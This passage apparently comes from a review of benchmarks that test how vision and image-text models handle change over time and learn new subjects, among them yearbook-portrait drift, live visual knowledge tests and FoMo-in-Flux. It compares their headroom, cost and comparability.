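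*Drift Happens* (2026) uses 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to identify the student's sex. The two labels stay the same while hairstyles and clothes change, and accuracy falls as the gap between the training and test years grows. Some years may also be harder for any model, regardless of its training data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes measures to separate this difficulty from a failure to adapt, and tries them on the portraits and on dated satellite images.

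More recent tests cover new events and concepts. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected pictures from news sites, YouTube and scientific papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. The simpler questions are about what a picture shows, such as the person, place or event. GPT-4.1, whose training data end in June 2024, answered 27.0% of these correctly on the news pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose data end seven months later, scored 28.0%. An image search tool raised GPT-4.1's score to 42.0%.

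These low scores are weak evidence that the models failed because the events were too recent. Fu and colleagues deleted any question that at least two of four strong models could answer, and the four included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This filter would have removed many of the questions that newer training data made easy. The test also has no older news pictures for comparison, so it is unclear how well the models would have done on events from 2022. The improvement from searching is more informative, because it means the answers were available and the model lacked them. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the new material and found that one pass through it was enough to update them, but it made their general visual perception somewhat worse.

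*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 image-text models on 560 concepts, 80 of which it classes as "time-lagged", meaning affected by change over time. A model counts as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold that about 5% of ordinary images pass. On the full set of images, models released in 2021 recognised an average of 30.4% of the time-lagged examples and models from 2025 recognised 54.2%, the largest rise among the seven categories. Recognition of culturally specific concepts fell from 77.8% to 66.2%.

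Newer training data are one plausible reason for the rise, but all five 2021 models were versions of OpenAI's CLIP and all four 2025 models were versions of SigLIP 2, so they also differed in design and training method. Overall, recognition did not improve steadily with the year of release. On a harder subset, the time-lagged scores rose much more, from 12.7% to 43.8%. However, Luo and colleagues chose that subset from images that one of the CLIP models matched poorly to their concepts, which put the 2021 group at a disadvantage.

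Dated material satisfies the headroom condition only if it includes something a model could not have learned from older data, such as the appearance of a new car or a COVID-19 test. Gradual change provides shared structure, since learning one year's fashions helps a model recognize the next year's. Whether the model gets feedback depends on how the tester uses the material. Garg and colleagues trained their models on each new year's data, so they could measure learning. Testing an old model on new pictures without further training measures only how out of date it is.

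### Updating one model over many datasets

Some models need to learn specialised subjects that were always on the web but were poorly covered in their training. Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, introduced the FoMo-in-Flux benchmark for this. It starts with a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images and updates it with 41 datasets on subjects such as snakes, traffic signs, factory faults and tissue samples. Another 22 datasets test whether the model keeps its earlier abilities.

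The 41 datasets arrive in 20 steps. In each step, the model trains on a roughly equal mixture of new image-text pairs, pairs from earlier steps and pairs from its original training data. Methods may store any amount of old data but must stay within a fixed computing budget. The budget is measured as the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by the method's peak memory use relative to ordinary fine-tuning, so a method that needs more memory gets fewer training steps.

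FoMo-in-Flux reports accuracy on its 41 training datasets separately from zero-shot accuracy on the other 22 datasets. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are among the 22, so the model never trains on them. ObjectNet is one of the 41, although its terms of use prohibit training on it.

To check that there was something to learn, Roth and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of the 41 datasets separately, and accuracy rose on every one. They also trained a model on all 41 at once to estimate what a method could achieve. This is better evidence of room for improvement than CLDyB provides. But the gains were measured from zero-shot accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from learning how a dataset uses its class names. A linear probe on the frozen features would show how much.

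They did not show that the material was absent from LAION. For two of the datasets, they asked ChatGPT for 100 obscure animals and 100 obscure objects, then used image generators to draw them. They removed any class in which more than 30% of the pictures were poor, which left 74 animals and 84 objects. Since they judged the pictures against photographs from Google Images, the concepts must have been on the web already, even if rare.

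The separate scores reveal a trade-off that accuracy on the new subjects alone would hide. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most but lost the most of the model's earlier ability. Methods that adjusted only a few of the network's values forgot little and learned little. One of the best compromises was to average the network's weights before and after each update:

merged weights = *w* × weights before + (1 − *w*) × weights after

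With *w* between 0.85 and 0.95, most of the old network remains after each step. The model learned less with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, but it kept its earlier abilities, which improved slightly at first.

FoMo-in-Flux provides plenty of feedback as captioned images, but it is less clear how much structure the subjects share. Learning to recognise one snake may help with another, but probably not with faults on a production line. The final scores combine all the updates, so they don't show whether an early update made a later one easier. Roth and colleagues tried presenting the data in six orders, including from easy to hard and by the year each dataset was released. The order affected how much a model learned and forgot along the way, but the final results were similar when the overall data were the same.

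### Cost and comparability

A test that adapts to a model can make results harder to compare. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate another whose weights they gradually changed, so they fully controlled the material. Dividing the same material into 5, 10 or 50 tasks changed which parts the network retained, even though total training stayed the same. Presenting the tasks in reverse order reversed the pattern. They conclude that results from different sequences are not directly comparable, even for the same method.

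This affects CLDyB when it builds a separate sequence for each method, which Chen and colleagues did to find individual weaknesses. Methods that replay stored images had the most trouble with sequences of similar tasks, while some others struggled when the tasks differed greatly. These results can help someone improve a method, but ranking methods by them means comparing estimates of each method's worst case, which is fair only if the search was equally successful for all of them. The sequences that CLDyB built from five methods together allow a direct comparison, but they are fixed once published.

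Tests split by date can compare two models whose training data end in different years only on pictures later than both dates, so the pictures have to be replaced as new models appear. FoMo-in-Flux gives every method the same starting network, data and compute budget. This makes the methods comparable, but a different starting network may already recognize more of the subjects.

The amount of computing these tests need also varies widely. CLDyB has to train several models on candidate tasks that it may then reject, so Chen and colleagues looked only one task ahead. Garg and colleagues' continual training on billions of pairs needed at least 2.7 times less computing than retraining from scratch every year, with similar results, but it still needs far more than testing a finished model.

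| Approach | Headroom | Shared structure | Feedback | Cost | Comparable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the prompt | Intended | Within each case only | Examples in the prompt | Low | Yes, on the same cases |
| CLDyB | Low scores, but learnable share unknown | Not measured | Labelled images | High, because of the search | Only on shared sequences |
| Date splits | Mainly for new concepts and designs | Gradual change between years | Only if the model trains on later data | Low for testing, very high for web-scale training | Only on data later than both models' training |
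| FoMo-in-Flux | Checked by fine-tuning on each dataset | Likely within subjects, not measured | Captioned images | Moderate, with a fixed budget | Yes, from the same starting network |
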